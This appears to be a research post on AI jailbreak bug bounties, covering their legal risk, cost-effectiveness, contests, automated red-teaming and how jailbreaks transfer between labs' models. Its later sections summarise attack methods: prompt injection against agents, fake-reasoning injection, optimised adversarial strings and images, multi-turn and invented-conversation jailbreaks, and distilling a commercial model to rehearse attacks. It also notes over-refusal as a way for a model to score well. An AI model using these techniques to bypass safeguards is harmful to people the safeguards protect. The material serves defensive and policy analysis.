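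### Does a record of flaws increase liability?

A bounty leaves the lab with a dated record of its model's weaknesses, which could hurt the lab in court. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote legal scholars who warned in 2024 that documenting a model's risks "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence." To prove negligence, a plaintiff generally must show that the company failed to take reasonable care against a harm it could have foreseen.

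Suppose a researcher reports a jailbreak in March, staff rate it as serious, and the lab plans a fix for June. In May someone uses the same method in an attack. The victims' lawyers could obtain the report and the rating, and argue that the lab had known of the danger for two months. Without a bounty, the lab might truthfully say nobody had told it. A non-disclosure agreement keeps the report out of the news but usually wouldn't keep it from a court.

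Barton-Cooper and Gleave think fear of liability may lead labs to ignore reports. They point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm from leading AI models, and backed away from it after public criticism. Anthropic opposed the bill from the start. OpenAI's testimony is good evidence that it cares about liability, but weak evidence that liability affects how any lab handles reports, since OpenAI runs a jailbreak bounty.

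Ignoring reports doesn't protect a lab very well from liability. Barton-Cooper kept evidence of the universal jailbreak he emailed to xAI, so a record exists even though the company didn't respond. Courts can also ask what a company should have known, and a lab that never looked for flaws may seem more careless than one that found and fixed them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that liability and regulatory pressure give labs a growing reason to take part in coordinated disclosure.

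A record of quick fixes could even help a lab's defence, because it would be evidence of reasonable care. The legal risk from keeping records is greatest for a lab that collects serious reports and leaves them unresolved, so opening a bounty without enough staff to fix the reported flaws could increase a lab's liability.

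## When is a bounty worth its cost to the lab?

A bounty is worth its cost if it prevents losses larger than what the lab spends on it. Nobody has published enough data to settle this for any AI lab, but a simple calculation shows what the answer depends on. The most important factor is the chance that someone would have exploited a flaw if the bounty hadn't turned it up, which labs can't observe.

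### A break-even rule

Suppose a programme finds $n$ flaws. Without the programme, there is a chance $q$ that somebody would have exploited each one before the lab found it. Each exploited flaw would cost the lab $L$, and a fix removes a share $s$ of that loss. If the programme costs $C$ in total, it pays when

$$n \times q \times s \times L > C$$

Here $q$ covers anyone who might exploit the flaw, not just the person who reported it. The share $s$ is below 1 because a fix may come late, it may block only some variants, or an attacker may switch to another jailbreak.

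Anthropic paid $95,000 in its first classifier bounty. Every other number in this example is an assumption. Say that the lab also spends $150,000 on staff time and $100,000 on fixes, that participants find five flaws, that each had a 5% chance of exploitation, and that a fix removes half the loss. The total cost is $345,000, so the break-even loss is

$$L = \frac{\$345{,}000}{5 \times 0.05 \times 0.5} = \frac{\$345{,}000}{0.125} \approx \$2.8 \text{ million}$$

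On these numbers, the programme prevents an eighth of a loss on average, so it covers its cost only if an exploited flaw would cost the lab at least eight times as much as the programme. At break-even, each of the five flaws is worth $69,000 to the lab. The assumed staff time may be too low. If all costs other than fixes were $271,000 to $390,000, a rough estimate for Anthropic's first round, the break-even loss would be $3.0 million to $3.9 million.

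A large lab could lose that much quickly. If its newest model earned $1 million a day (another made-up figure), a 19-day suspension like Fable 5's would cost the lab $19 million in sales, minus whatever customers spent on its older models instead.

### Which assumption matters most?

The table shows how the break-even loss changes with $q$ and $s$ when the other figures stay the same.

| Chance of exploitation ($q$) | Fix removes 25% of the loss | Fix removes 50% | Fix removes 90% |
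|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $138 million | $69 million | $38 million |
| 1% | $28 million | $14 million | $7.7 million |
| 5% | $5.5 million | $2.8 million | $1.5 million |
| 20% | $1.4 million | $0.7 million | $0.4 million |

The answer changes by a factor of 100 down a column, but by a factor of less than four along a row. The share $s$ could be much lower than 25% if jailbreaks are abundant. The lab does have some control over $s$ through the speed and breadth of its fixes, but it has less control over $q$.

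The best evidence on $q$ comes from web browsers. For *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues collected 25,358 valid security reports about Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome, and 6,066 about Firefox. They could identify only 37 Chromium flaws and 18 Firefox flaws that attackers had exploited, equal to about 0.15% and 0.3% of the number of reports. If $q$ were 0.15% for jailbreaks, the break-even loss would be $92 million.

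That figure is probably too pessimistic. Attackers would have exploited more browser flaws if nobody had reported and patched them, and some attacks go undetected. The reports also include many minor flaws that no attacker would want. But a biological jailbreak does serious damage only if it is used by someone who wants to make a weapon and can do the rest of the work. Such people are rare, so $q$ could easily be below 1% for the jailbreaks that labs pay most for. Those bounties would then be worth their cost only if $L$ is very large.

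An average $q$ can also mislead. Atefi and colleagues found that all the exploited Chromium flaws affected versions in general use, compared with 78.9% of the flaws that outsiders reported. A lab gets more for its money if it pays for the kinds of flaws attackers want, and restricting rewards to universal jailbreaks in one dangerous domain is a reasonable way to do that.

The number of flaws found also varies widely, from one to 13 high-risk flaws in Anthropic's later rounds. If the programme in the example finds one flaw instead of five, the break-even loss rises to $13.8 million. If it finds none, no value of $L$ makes it worth its cost under this rule.

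But the rule leaves out the value of failed attacks, which provide training data for classifiers and some evidence that the safeguards work. A lab that would otherwise hire contractors to make those attacks could save money by running a bounty, even if $q$ were close to zero. For such a lab, the useful comparison is between a bounty and other kinds of testing.

### Losses to the lab and harm to the public

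The loss $L$ includes only what the lab itself would lose, such as sales, customers' trust, legal costs and fines. If someone uses a jailbreak to hurt people, most of the harm falls on the victims.

Suppose each exploited flaw would cost the lab $2 million and the public $50 million, with everything else as in the example. The expected benefit to the lab is $0.125 \times \$2$ million, or $250,000, which is less than the $345,000 cost. The expected benefit to everyone, including the lab, is $0.125 \times \$52$ million, or $6.5 million, almost 19 times the cost. A lab that considered only its own costs and benefits would cancel the programme, and society would be much worse off.

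Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026) argue in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* that, for ordinary software, a vendor loses less from a weaker bounty than society does. One reason is that the vendor saves money on rewards but society doesn't, because a reward only moves money from the company to a researcher. In the example, society doesn't spend the $95,000, but it does give up whatever else the researchers could have done with their time.

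The gap is likely to be widest for the worst harms, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. An engineered pandemic could do trillions of dollars of damage, and no lawsuit could make a lab pay for most of it. Liability therefore gives a lab a much weaker reason to prevent harms on that scale than to prevent harms it could afford to pay for.

A flaw can also hurt the lab more than the public. If the Amazon researchers' bypass of Fable 5 was as minor as Anthropic says, it did the public almost no harm but still cost Anthropic weeks of sales. A lab therefore has a commercial reason to pay for reports of embarrassing flaws, even when the money would do more good spent on dangerous ones.

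If a bounty benefits a lab too little to justify its cost, someone else could fund it. *Bug Bounty of Last Resort* (2021) proposes a very large programme for buying software flaws, partly because start-ups and open-source projects struggle to fund their own. It compares the programme's cost with cybercrime losses in general, which is the right comparison for a public funder. A government could use the same reasoning to fund jailbreak bounties. Other labs may benefit too, and their gains, like the public's, don't appear in the accounts of the lab that pays.

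### How bounties compare with other ways of finding flaws

A lab has several alternatives, and they differ in what it pays for as well as in how much it pays.

| Method | What the lab pays for | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house testing | Salaries | Full access, even to unfinished models | Testers may share the designers' blind spots |
| Contracted experts | Hours | Steady effort on a hard target | The lab pays for failed attempts |
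| Government institutes | Mostly access and staff support | Independence and weapons expertise | Limited capacity, with priorities the lab doesn't set |
| Automated tools | Computing and set-up | Huge volume and easy retesting | Poor coverage outside what the tools can attack |
| Prize contests | A fixed prize pool | Many testers, and labs can share the cost | A short run on scenarios chosen in advance |
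| Bounties | Successful reports | Many outsiders with different skills | Uneven effort and costly triage |

The classic evidence for bounties comes from browsers. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) found that over three years Google had spent about $580,000 on 501 rewards for flaws in Chrome, and Mozilla had spent about $570,000 on 190 for flaws in Firefox. The rewarded reports accounted for 28% of the patched flaws in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's.

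SecurityWeek's *Bug Bounty Programs More Cost-Effective Than Hiring Security Experts* reports the study's finding that Chrome's programme cost $485 a day and Firefox's $658, compared with about $500 for one developer on a browser security team. For roughly the cost of one employee, Google rewarded 371 reports of flaws in the released version of Chrome, while its most productive in-house researcher had found 263. Each company also recruited at least three of its programme's regular participants.

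This is good evidence that bounties can be cheap, but it applies only partly to AI labs. The daily costs appear to cover rewards but not the staff who handled the reports, and Finifter and colleagues warned that the balance might differ for other kinds of software. In the worked example, each flaw costs the lab $69,000, about 60 times the average Chrome reward. The figure is higher partly because it includes staff time and fixes, and partly because universal jailbreaks are much rarer than browser bugs.

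Bounties and in-house testing work best together, at least for browsers. Atefi and colleagues found that outsiders and staff reported significantly different types of flaws in both Chromium and Firefox. Something similar seems to happen with AI models, since the UK AI Security Institute got past Fable 5's safeguards when nobody in the private bounty had. A lab that used only the method with the lowest cost per flaw would miss flaws that other methods find.

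### How restrictions change the value of a bounty

The labs' application and secrecy requirements save triage time but put off some good researchers.

Oyama and colleagues model this trade-off for software. They extend a 2024 model by Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, in which researchers and attackers race to find the same severe flaws. The 2024 model assumes that processing reports costs the company nothing, and finds that a company that sets its rewards well earns more with a bounty than without one. Oyama and colleagues add the cost of triage and the cost to researchers of meeting submission rules, such as paying a deposit or providing a working demonstration. These rules don't slow attackers, who never submit reports.

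In the main example, stricter rules cut the number of expert researchers from about 26 to nine. If triage is free, the company's total costs rise by 9% because attackers more often find flaws before researchers do. If triage is expensive enough, stricter rules lower the company's total costs. Strict rules backfire most often for companies that would lose the most from an attack.

The numbers are illustrative, and the model includes no junk reports, so it leaves out the main benefit of the rules. The result also depends on the company keeping its reward fixed. In the main example, a company that keeps adjusting its reward never gains from stricter rules, because it can discourage reports by paying less.

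Labs can still apply the basic reasoning to secrecy agreements. At break-even in the earlier example, a flaw is worth $69,000. If an agreement drives away a researcher who would have found one flaw, the agreement has to be worth at least that much in avoided leaks and saved staff time. It may well be worth that for a working biological jailbreak, but the case is weaker for a jailbreak the lab has already fixed.

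### Gray Swan's contests

Prize contests avoid some of these costs because many people attack the same scenarios and software can do most of the judging. Gray Swan's October 2026 contest, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, is its largest so far. Kahn reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes. If they split it equally, each paid $75,000, less than Anthropic paid out in its first classifier bounty.

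Participants attacked AI agents with prompt injections for three weeks, with new scenarios each week. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the contest targeted production agents, which makes the results more relevant to real products. Gray Swan required a person to operate each agent being tested. It also runs private contests for labs, sometimes on models without guardrails. Participants in these private contests are vetted and sign non-disclosure agreements.

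An earlier contest gives a better idea of what prize money buys. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week event with a $40,000 prize pool. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded, which works out to $4.63 in prizes per success. Participants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 main scenarios, but Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13.

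Judging was cheap because in most scenarios a program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, and a language model scored whether the agent's final answer hid it. This works well when success means a specific action, such as opening a garage door, but less well when someone has to decide whether an answer about biology is correct and useful.

The price of $4.63 makes the contest look cheaper than it was because it leaves out the platform, the models and the staff. Many of the successes were also near-copies, and a lab would learn much less from later copies of an attack than from the first. The researchers identified five groups of very similar attacks that worked across several scenarios, and four of those groups were each written by one person.

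Organisers can also pay for things that bounties usually ignore. In a 2025 contest with a $170,000 pool, Gray Swan set aside $10,000 for people who found over-refusals and $5,000 for newcomers who broke a model for the first time. Rewarding over-refusals makes sense because a lab could otherwise do well just by making its model refuse more.

However, skilled testers may become harder to find. The top performer in the original arena was a lawyer from Melbourne, but Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents takes much more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, so fewer people are able and willing to do it. If good testers become scarcer, labs will have to pay more for human reports just as automated attacks become cheaper.

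### What are human reports worth when machines can attack?

Automated testing mostly changes $q$. Suppose attackers find a particular flaw at a steady rate $a$ and the lab finds it at a steady rate $d$. If the two search independently and the model stays in use until one of them succeeds, the chance that attackers get there first is

$$q = \frac{a}{a+d}$$

With made-up rates of 1% a month for attackers and 19% for the lab, $q$ is 5%. If automated testing triples the lab's rate, $q$ falls to 1.7% and the break-even loss in the example rises from $2.8 million to about $8 million. If it triples both rates, $q$ stays at 5%. So automated testing reduces the value of a human report only if it raises the lab's rate by a larger factor than the attackers' rate.

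Mozilla's rules for Firefox already include something like this. People had been submitting duplicates and racing the company's internal tools to the same bugs. *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) reserves a seven-day window for Mozilla's own automated methods to find security issues. In effect, the company no longer wants to pay people for what those methods would find within a week, and it hopes to steer researchers towards original work.

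The strongest evidence that machines can replace human testers comes from OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026), which describes a model trained to attack other models. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios in a copy of Gray Swan's prompt injection arena, compared with 13% for people. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections.

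The gap between 84% and 13% is too large to dismiss, but the two figures don't reflect equal effort. If the human figure comes from the original contest, as seems likely, participants split their time among 13 models, and GPT-5.1 joined only for the second main wave. GPT-Red was expensive to build, since OpenAI trained it with as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs. Once a lab has paid for the training, each further attack is cheap, which favours large labs with many models to test.

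People and automated attackers also find some of the same attacks. OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with a new class of attack that plants fake reasoning for the model to follow. Dziemian and colleagues identified 27 strategies that people used in the contest they describe. The one with the highest success rate had almost the same name as GPT-Red's attack, and people used it in nearly 14,000 submissions. It isn't clear who found it first. But once OpenAI's own attacker could produce such attacks, another report of one from a person would have been worth little to the company.

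Automated tools that a lab can buy or download seem much less thorough. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on 46 scenarios in ten real agent applications. The tools' success rates ranged from 21.0% to 25.4%, and all four together succeeded in only 18 scenarios. The other 28 may have been secure, or the tools may have failed to attack them properly. People didn't attempt the same scenarios, so it's unknown how many a good bounty participant would have broken.

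Even with GPT-Red, about 3.8% of stronger prompt injections still succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder. gmagazine's *OpenAI Details GPT-Red* reports that OpenAI still needs people for attacks that use images or take several turns. GPT-Red's published results concern prompt injection, so they are weak evidence about universal jailbreaks in biology.

Automation could even make an original human report more valuable. OpenAI says human testers produce useful examples, but not in the number or variety needed to train a model. If a lab can turn one person's new idea into thousands of variants and train against them all, the fix should remove more of the loss, which raises $s$.

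A lab with weak safeguards has less need to pay for new attacks, because known ones still work on its models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests new models with attacks from its contests. In November 2026, it estimated that a single attempt to get help with biological weapons from Google's Gemini 4 Neon had a 6.2% chance of success. At that rate, 1,000 automated attempts would produce about 62 successes. The developer of such a model should fix the weaknesses found in those tests before it pays outsiders up to $50,000 for a jailbreak. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) suggests that the strength of safeguards varies enormously between labs, so a bounty could be worth its cost for some labs but not others.

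OpenAI doesn't appear to treat automation as a replacement for outside researchers. It doubled its biology reward in the same month it announced GPT-Red, and in November it planned a security sprint in which outside researchers would work with AI (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*).

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* asks labs to study whether their bounties help at all, because the effect may be negligible. A lab with a good automated attacker could start by running it on the same version of the model that bounty participants are attacking, without showing it their reports. The share of rewarded flaws that the attacker also found within a week or a month would give the lab an estimate of $d$. The comparison would also show which rewards paid for flaws that the attacker missed.

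## Do flaws found in one lab's model work on other labs' models?

Often they do, but results range from no measurable effect to success rates above 90%. Much of this variation seems to depend on how well protected the second model is. Attacks copied unchanged from one model to another have worked well on older and weakly guarded models, but much less well on recent Claude models. The idea behind an attack tends to carry over better than its exact wording, because attackers can adapt the idea to each new model.

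### What can carry over

A jailbreak transfers when it was made for one model but also works on another. Suppose the reader who found an opening message that made a puzzle magazine's chatbot reveal almost any solution pastes the same message into a rival magazine's chatbot. If she gets the solutions there too, the exact prompt has transferred. If the rival's chatbot refuses that message but reveals the solutions once she rewords it and keeps the same trick, the two chatbots share a vulnerability pattern.

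A defence can also carry over. Suppose the first magazine collects fifty messages of this kind and trains a filter to recognise them. If the rival trains its own filter on the same messages, it might block the trick before any of its readers tries it.

A lab that hears of a jailbreak in a competitor's model and tests only that exact prompt could wrongly conclude that its own model is safe. Most published experiments also replay exact prompts, because this takes little effort, so they probably understate how many weaknesses different labs' models share.

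A jailbreak transfers only if the second model would have refused without it. When Anthropic argued that the bypass of Fable 5 was minor, it pointed out that other models could produce the same demonstration. That is evidence of a shared capability, but it doesn't show that the bypass transferred, because a model that does the task when asked plainly has no safeguard for a jailbreak to get past.

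### How the concern began

The main reason researchers worry about flaws carrying over between labs' models is a 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They wrote a program that searches for a string of characters that, when added to a harmful request, makes a model more likely to start its answer by agreeing. The search needs access to the model's internal calculations, so they ran it on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Some of the strings also worked on other companies' closed models. An attacker could therefore develop an attack privately on a free model, then use it on a commercial one without making hundreds of failed attempts that the company might notice.

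Attacks of that kind have become less effective. Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026) point out in *ContextualJailbreak* that the strings often read as gibberish, so a filter that measures how improbable a text is can catch them. Old jailbreaks that people wrote by hand have also become much less effective, at least on stronger models. When the same paper tested a collection of them, Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, gave harmful and nearly complete answers to every request, while gpt-oss-120B, a larger open-weight model from OpenAI, did so for only 8% of requests.

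Many newer attacks use ordinary language and build up to the harmful request over several turns. Labs train models to stay consistent with what came earlier in a chat, and Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues think these attacks exploit that training. If so, the attacks should transfer fairly well to other labs' models, because every lab wants its chatbot to follow a conversation.

### Which models share weaknesses?

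In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tried to predict when a jailbreak will transfer. They tested 20 open-weight models from Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model). They applied 33 jailbreak methods to each of 313 harmful requests and had every model answer each of the resulting 10,329 prompts ten times. Another model scored each of the roughly two million answers from 0, for a refusal or a useless answer, to 1, for a fully helpful and harmful one.

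They used these scores in two ways. If $s_1, \dots, s_{10}$ are the scores of a model's ten answers to one prompt, then

$$\text{strength} = \frac{s_1 + \dots + s_{10}}{10}, \qquad \text{success} = \max(s_1, \dots, s_{10})$$

The researchers tested whether jailbreaks transfer from one model, the source, to another, the target. They measured a jailbreak's strength on the source as its average score across attempts, and its success on the target as its highest score. A jailbreak that scores 0 nine times and 0.8 once would have a strength of 0.08 but a success score of 0.8. The researchers counted a jailbreak as working on the target if its success score was at least 0.5, since an attacker needs only one good answer.

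They also needed a measure of how similar two models are. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they recorded the list of numbers that a model computes internally about four-fifths of the way through its layers. They then found the 100 other prompts with the closest lists, which are that prompt's nearest neighbours. One model might place a request for a soup recipe near other recipes, while another places it near questions about cold weather. The similarity of two models is

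$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{neighbour links found in both models}}{\text{neighbour links found in at least one model}}$$

If two models share 50 of each prompt's 100 neighbours, their similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. The researchers used only harmless prompts so that the measure wouldn't simply reflect how the models refuse.

Finally, they tested how well a prompt's strength on the source predicts its success on the target, using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This score is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that worked on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed on the target. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect prediction. They calculated it for all 380 pairs of models, counting each direction separately, and averaged the two directions.

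Very similar models always had a high AUROC, meaning that the jailbreaks that were strong on one were generally the ones that worked on the other. Close similarity therefore seems to be enough for two models to share weaknesses, but it isn't necessary, because some dissimilar pairs also had a high AUROC. The relationship between similarity and AUROC was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. However, that group contains only six models, three of them versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters, so it provides weak evidence about the much larger models that labs sell.

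A high AUROC also doesn't mean that most jailbreaks transfer. If only ten of the 10,329 prompts worked on the target, and those ten were the strongest on the source, the AUROC would be a perfect 1 even though 99.9% of the prompts failed. The score is more useful for deciding which of another lab's jailbreaks to check first than for estimating how many will work.

### Training one model on another's answers

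Angell and colleagues next tested whether making two models more alike would make jailbreaks transfer better between them. They used distillation, which trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. Each student was trained on its teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. The researchers mixed in 5,120 of the student's own refusals so that it would keep refusing, but they included none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests.

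The researchers did this with three pairs of models, each pair drawn from two families. The similarity between Google's Gemma-2 27B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B rose the most, from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the two models went from sharing about 44 in every 100 neighbours to about 59. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the student became more likely to work on the teacher, both for the standard set of jailbreaks and for new attacks that the researchers built on the student.

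This experiment is better evidence of causation than the comparison of 380 pairs, but its result could have another explanation. If the extra training made a student harder to break, only the most powerful jailbreaks would still count as strong on it, and those would work better on any target. Training the same student on a third model's answers would show whether the particular teacher matters.

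If the result holds, a flaw found in a model that a company trained on Claude's answers would be more likely to work on Claude, even if all those answers were harmless. A flaw found in Claude would plausibly be more likely to work on that model too, since the similarity measure is the same in both directions, but the experiment measured transfer only from student to teacher. Distillation within a family, such as from one Llama model to a smaller one, barely changed similarity. Angell and colleagues suggest this is because the smaller models in a family have often already learned from a larger one or from the same data.

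An attacker could also use distillation deliberately, by collecting a commercial model's harmless answers, training a student model on them, and practising attacks on the student. The company would see only harmless requests until the attack was ready.

### What happened with commercial models?

Angell and colleagues tested only open-weight models. In 2026 four groups of researchers tried attacks from one model on commercial models from other labs:

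- Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *JailBound*, used a program to optimise text prompts against an open Qwen model, then sent them to other models.
- Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, optimised an image to send along with a harmful request. They call the method UltraBreak.
- Lin, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ICON*, generated conversations that build up to the harmful request over several turns.
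- Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues used an invented conversation, with separate turns for the user and the model, that ended in the harmful request. They took 40 attacks that had fully succeeded on gpt-oss-120B and replayed them unchanged.

| Attack type | Source | Target | Success on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised text | Qwen2.5-14B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21% |
| Optimised text | Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4.1 | 30% |
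| Optimised text | Qwen2.5-14B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36% |
| Optimised image | Qwen2-VL-7B | GPT-5 | 26% (24% with no attack) |
| Optimised image | Qwen2-VL-7B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% (30% with no attack) |
| Multi-turn conversation | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | 96% |
| Multi-turn conversation | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 4 | 92% |
| Multi-turn conversation | GPT-4o | Qwen-Max | 68% |
| Invented conversation | gpt-oss-120B | GPT-4o-mini | 90% |
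| Invented conversation | gpt-oss-120B | GPT-5 | 70% |
| Invented conversation | gpt-oss-120B | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% |
| Invented conversation | gpt-oss-120B | Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% |
| Invented conversation | gpt-oss-120B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15% |

These figures vary too much to average, partly because the models differ and partly because the researchers chose and graded their attacks differently.

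An attack's success rate is evidence of transfer only if it exceeds the rate at which the model answers the same requests without the attack. The image attack succeeded on 20% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model answered 30% of them with no attack at all. For GPT-5, the attack raised the rate by two percentage points. The percentages are consistent with a test of 50 requests, in which case that gain is a single answer. Cui and colleagues had left out the most harmful requests, partly so that the companies wouldn't ban them, which probably explains why the models answered so many without any attack. On older and smaller commercial models, the image raised average success from 20% to 32%.

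The text attack has a similar problem. Wu and colleagues optimised prompts that were already jailbreaks. On Llama-3.1-8B, 21% of the starting prompts worked, compared with 41% of the prompts optimised against the Qwen model. So about half of that success may have needed no optimisation against Qwen.

Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues graded answers from 0 to 5, and the table counts an answer as a success if it scored at least 4. A 4 means nearly complete instructions that a competent person could use after a little more research, and a 5 means a detailed guide that a novice could follow. If only a 5 counts, the success rate falls from 70% to 17.5% on GPT-5, from 90% to 27.5% on GPT-4o-mini, and to 7.5% or less on the two Claude models. The lower figures are more relevant to a bounty concerned with novices.

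Lin and colleagues used a much easier pass mark, 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also replayed only conversations that had already worked on the source model, whereas Wu and colleagues replayed everything, although their optimised prompts worked only about 60% of the time on the source. If every prompt that worked on GPT-4.1 had also worked on the source, counting only prompts that worked on the source would raise Wu and colleagues' transfer rate from 29.5% to about 49% (29.5/60). This difference in selection could therefore explain a sizeable part of the gap between the two papers.

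**How old and how large is the target?** GPT-4o was already easy to break when Lin and colleagues tested it. Eight other multi-turn methods, aimed directly at it, succeeded between 73% and 95.5% of the time, so a 96% transfer rate to GPT-4o mostly shows that it was weak. Cui and colleagues got poor results against GPT-5 and Claude, which they attribute to making the image with a model far smaller than its targets. In their tests on open models, transfer improved when the source model was larger or the target smaller. They didn't have enough computing power to try a source as large as a leading commercial model.

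Age and size can't fully explain how well a model resists attacks, though. Claude Opus 4.7 was no harder to break than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, and both held up far better than GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash against the same 40 attacks.

People outside the labs can't easily tell whether a test of a commercial model included the lab's classifiers, because a refusal may come from the model's own training or from a separate classifier. Wu and colleagues list filters among several possible reasons for Claude's low figure and don't try to separate them. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues credit Anthropic's safety training for Claude's better results, but their experiment can't rule out classifiers. Only 10 of the 50 requests in their original test set concerned chemistry or biology, so Anthropic's classifiers for weapons of mass destruction probably don't fully explain those results.

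The small number of weapons requests also limits what we can conclude about bounties from these papers. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for universal jailbreaks in biology, where their classifiers are strictest. The four groups used broad test sets covering subjects such as harassment, misinformation and ordinary crime. A transferred attack might get a model to produce misinformation but be blocked when used with a biology question. To measure whether the jailbreaks that labs buy transfer, someone would have to try one from a successful bounty report on other labs' models with all their usual safeguards running.

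### Does a stronger attack transfer better?

Angell and colleagues found that jailbreaks that were strong on the source model were more likely to work on similar targets. Wu and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this. They optimised one version of their prompts to be strong and stable on the source model, and another to sit in sensitive regions, where small changes made a large difference to the model's behaviour. The stable version usually worked better on the model it was built for, but the sensitive version transferred better to every target. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the sensitive version succeeded 25.5% of the time, compared with 16.1% for the stable version.

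Both findings could be right, because the researchers tested different kinds of prompts. Angell and colleagues used a fixed set of jailbreaks that nobody had tuned to their 20 models. If one of those is strong on one model, it probably exploits something that other models share. A program that keeps adjusting a prompt to raise its score on one model can start to exploit that model's peculiarities, and the prompt may then work less well on other models.

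Cui and colleagues saw the same problem with images. An image optimised with few constraints worked very well on the source model but poorly on others. The attack transferred better when they randomly moved, turned and resized the image during optimisation, so that it couldn't depend on exact pixels.

Knowing how a researcher found a jailbreak therefore helps the lab that receives the bounty report judge how likely the jailbreak is to work on other labs' models. A prompt fitted to one model through thousands of automated adjustments is less likely to work on them than an equally successful prompt that a person wrote in plain language.

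### The target matters more than the source

Angell and colleagues averaged the two directions of transfer between each pair of models, which hides a large difference. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues reported each direction separately for four open-weight models. The rows below list the models on which they found the attacks, and the columns list the models on which they replayed them. Success again means a score of at least 4 out of 5.

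| Source | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20B | Llama 3.1 70B | gpt-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | – | 16% | 64% | 2% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 82% | – | 70% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | 8% | – | 6% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 70% | 72% | 46% | – |

Attacks found on Llama 3.1 70B worked on Qwen3-8B 92% of the time and on gpt-oss-120B only 6% of the time. Between gpt-oss-120B and the smaller model in the same family, 72% of attacks transferred from the larger to the smaller, but only 24% transferred the other way. The strength of the target's safeguards can explain this gap, while a similarity score can't because it is the same in both directions.

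Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues conclude that attacks found on stronger models tend to work on weaker ones, and they suggest using large open models to find attacks that transfer widely. Their figures only partly support this. Attacks found on gpt-oss-120B did well on average, but partly because that average excludes gpt-oss-120B itself, the hardest target. On the two targets where attacks from both gpt-oss models were tested, the smaller model's attacks did better, averaging 76% compared with 58%. The results clearly show that a hard target resists attacks found on other models, but they are weaker evidence that attacks found on a hard target transfer especially well.

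The table also fits the idea that related models share weaknesses. Each gpt-oss model was much easier to break with attacks found on the other than with attacks found on Qwen or Llama. The 40 attacks from gpt-oss-120B worked equally often on GPT-5, which OpenAI also made, and on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. A shared developer might have helped them work on GPT-5, but it can't be the main reason.

Lab bounties should produce the same lopsided result. If Anthropic buys a jailbreak that gets past Claude's safeguards, a lab with weaker safeguards has good reason to worry about it, but a jailbreak bought by that lab is less likely to be a problem for Anthropic. Some reports will be exceptions because they expose a mistake in one company's set-up. Other labs probably learned nothing about their own models from the installation error in Anthropic's first classifier bounty.

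### Shared vulnerability patterns

An attacker who knows the pattern behind a jailbreak can do better than one who only copies the prompt. When Lin and colleagues used their method directly on Qwen-Max, adapting each conversation, it succeeded on all 200 test requests. When they replayed conversations that had worked on GPT-4o, 68% succeeded on Qwen-Max. The bar for success was low in both cases, but the comparison suggests that the models fully shared the underlying weakness, even though about a third of the exact prompts failed.

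The same pattern is stronger for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the evidence comes from different papers. Lin and colleagues broke the model's safeguards on 97% of requests when they could adapt their attack to its responses, whereas the text prompts that Wu and colleagues copied from a Qwen model worked 21% of the time. The two papers used different types of attack and different criteria for success, so the gap between these figures doesn't precisely measure how much adaptation helps. Still, a low success rate for copied prompts is poor evidence that a model is safe from someone who keeps trying.

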